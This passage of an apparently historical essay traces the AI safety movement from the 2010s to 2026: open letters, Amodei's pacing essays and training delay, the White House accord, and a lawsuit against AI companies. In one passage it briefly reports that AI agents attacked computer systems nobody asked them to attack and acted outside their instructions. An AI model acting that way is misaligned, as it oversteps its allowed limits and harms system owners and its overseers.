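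These nine are among the best-known participants, so their careers are not typical of everyone who went. Even so, people from the same small meeting built advanced AI, tested it and, in Christiano's case, became responsible for its safety as a government official. Six of the nine worked at some point for a company trying to build AGI.

People who had attended the conference later signed different texts. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Sutskever signed the extinction statement but are not among the pause letter's prominent signatories. Krakovna signed the pause letter while working for Hassabis. Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic, signed it too, although the proposed pause would have stopped the company from training its next models.

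Tallinn had known Amodei since at least 2011, when he failed to persuade him over the phone that AGI was likely to be disastrous. Ten years later he invested in Amodei's company, which its founders presented as a safer way to build AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 for its medical promise and quickly came to understand the risks. He doesn't mention the phone call, but the transcript shows that he had heard the argument three years before joining the field and doubted it, so it probably took his own experience of AI to convince him.

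### Rival laboratories ask to slow down

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was close to what people inside the leading companies had refused in 2023. The statement had 1,134 signatures soon after publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number later rose to 1,171.

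The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and John Schulman. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, and at least three of them (Amodei, Olah and Schulman) signed. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but not yet for a slowdown, and in that respect their request resembles the call for research in the 2015 letter.

Amodei went further in September. His first essay proposed three steps:

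1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

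Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that during 2026, AI agents at several companies had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack or had otherwise acted outside their instructions. The other was that AI was now helping to build its successors, as Good had imagined, so progress was speeding up.

Altman quickly supported the essay. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Competitors who agree to produce less may break American competition law, so Amodei asked the government to mediate or grant waivers. Lehane did not expect to need a waiver and pointed out that airlines already share safety information.

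Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption from competition law together, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Their criticism was a more specific version of the self-interest explanation from the 2010s, since they could say exactly what the companies stood to gain.

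Gomez had an interest too, because Cohere competes with these companies. There is also some evidence against his argument, since OpenAI was backing a bill that would require audits of only the top laboratories, which would burden OpenAI more than Cohere. The largest companies could still influence the standards that smaller ones later had to meet. An exemption limited to sharing safety information would be easier to defend than one that let competitors agree on when to release their products.

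### Six weeks, and who thought it was enough

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole industry. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The pause letter's signers had asked for more than four times as long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage describing Anthropic's delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

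The delay is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because Anthropic could lose customers over it. It came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic recruit, as Amodei explained. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them, so that those companies will copy it, which he calls a "race to the top".

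Several people who shared Amodei's fear were disappointed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thought the American lead over China was much shorter than that, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he wanted development to resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

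Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the race to the top itself. Anthropic can do more to improve its competitors' practices when it is ahead, but staying ahead also pushes them to develop AI faster, as Amodei admitted. Mowshowitz thought the benefit did not justify the acceleration, because he considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". The disagreement resembles the one over Altman's case for founding OpenAI.

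### The White House accord and the lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

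The executives at the meeting included Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Musk had lost his case against OpenAI four months earlier, and in 2017 Zuckerberg had called warnings like Musk's irresponsible. Their agreement on audits is weak evidence that they now agreed about the danger. The accord's title is also misleading, because the administration had decided to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

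In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a California court to stop the companies from endangering the public. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relied heavily on what the companies' own leaders had said.

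The lawyers quoted Musk's 2014 remark about summoning the demon and Altman's 2015 essay on the danger of superhuman AI. They also quoted Zuckerberg on "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence", a concern he had shown little sign of in 2017. The founders' old warnings had helped make fear of superintelligent AI respectable, and opponents were now using them to argue that the companies knew the danger of what they were doing.

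Some of these quotations are weaker evidence than the lawyers suggest. The lawyers wrote that the companies assign high odds to extreme devastation, including everyone's death, but Amodei's 25% was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean many outcomes short of extinction. Anthropic had also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but it did so in a filing for its stock market listing, where companies have good legal reasons to mention every risk.

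The lawsuit complicates the theory that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, because a warning that helps a company raise money may later be used against it in court. If the case succeeds, executives will have a reason to say less in public, and historians will find it harder to tell what those executives believe.

### ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio

The Future of Life Institute existed for nine years before it called for a pause in AI development. Its founders' worry had changed little in that time, so the alliance of the 2010s cannot by itself explain the campaigns of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious additional causes. They let millions of people talk to a machine that seemed to understand them, and they surprised many AI researchers.

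Hinton and Bengio are the most important examples. When Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, he said he had once expected machines to surpass people in 30 to 50 years or longer, but no longer did. Bengio told the US Senate that July that he had also shortened his forecast, and mentioned the leap made by systems like ChatGPT. Their accounts fit Legg's recollection of when they changed their minds.

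Hinton and Bengio mainly changed their view of when the danger would arrive. Both had signed the 2015 letter, and both had worked for years in a field where Russell was explaining what might go wrong. The new models made the danger described in the older arguments seem close. Without those arguments, the two might still have become worried, since both could have worked out for themselves that something cleverer than people could be difficult to control. But they would have had fewer institutes to work with and no experienced organisers ready to collect their signatures.

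Their support mattered because they were two of the founders of deep learning. In 2015, sceptics could point out that most of the famous people warning about superintelligence had never built an AI system.

Observed failures later became a separate cause of fear. In 2023 the case for expecting a catastrophe still depended mostly on reasoning about future machines. By 2026 Amodei and the lawyers suing his company could both point to things AI agents had done, without relying on Bostrom's arguments.

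### What came from the 2010s and what was new

The people and organisations show the clearest continuity. The Future of Life Institute organised two of the three later texts. The Center for AI Safety dates only from 2022, but Open Philanthropy gave it about $5 million that year. Other money was new. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute its largest gift, worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

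The open letter was also a familiar method by 2023. Scientists had campaigned this way against nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the alliance revived the method. Since 2023, the Future of Life Institute has published further letters on licensing AI, long-term threats and keeping AI "pro-human".

Some of the policies resemble earlier proposals. Amodei's speed limit on self-improving AI, for example, resembles one of the Asilomar principles of 2017 and one of Altman's proposals of 2015. But as far as the published record shows, nobody in the earlier period had proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees.

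The largest change was in who took part. In the 2010s the campaign relied on private conferences, grants and famous names. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that long preferred to work in private, partly because its members feared that publicity would start an AI race. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's book helped inspire OpenAI. By 2026 even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had turned to the public, and in February they met Senator Bernie Sanders.

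Transformer cites a poll in which extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI, behind issues such as jobs and surveillance. That March, a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Much of the anger about data centres and chatbots' effects on children probably grew independently of Bostrom, Musk and the meeting in San Juan.

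Campaigners disagree about whether to join forces with this wider opposition. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people who fear extinction will never match the industry's money without allies. One political group backed by AI executives and venture capitalists reports raising more than $75 million, over ten times the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants. The commentator Anton Leicht replies that the safety movement's main strength is its expert credibility, and that a movement that takes up every cause may drop extinction from its demands.
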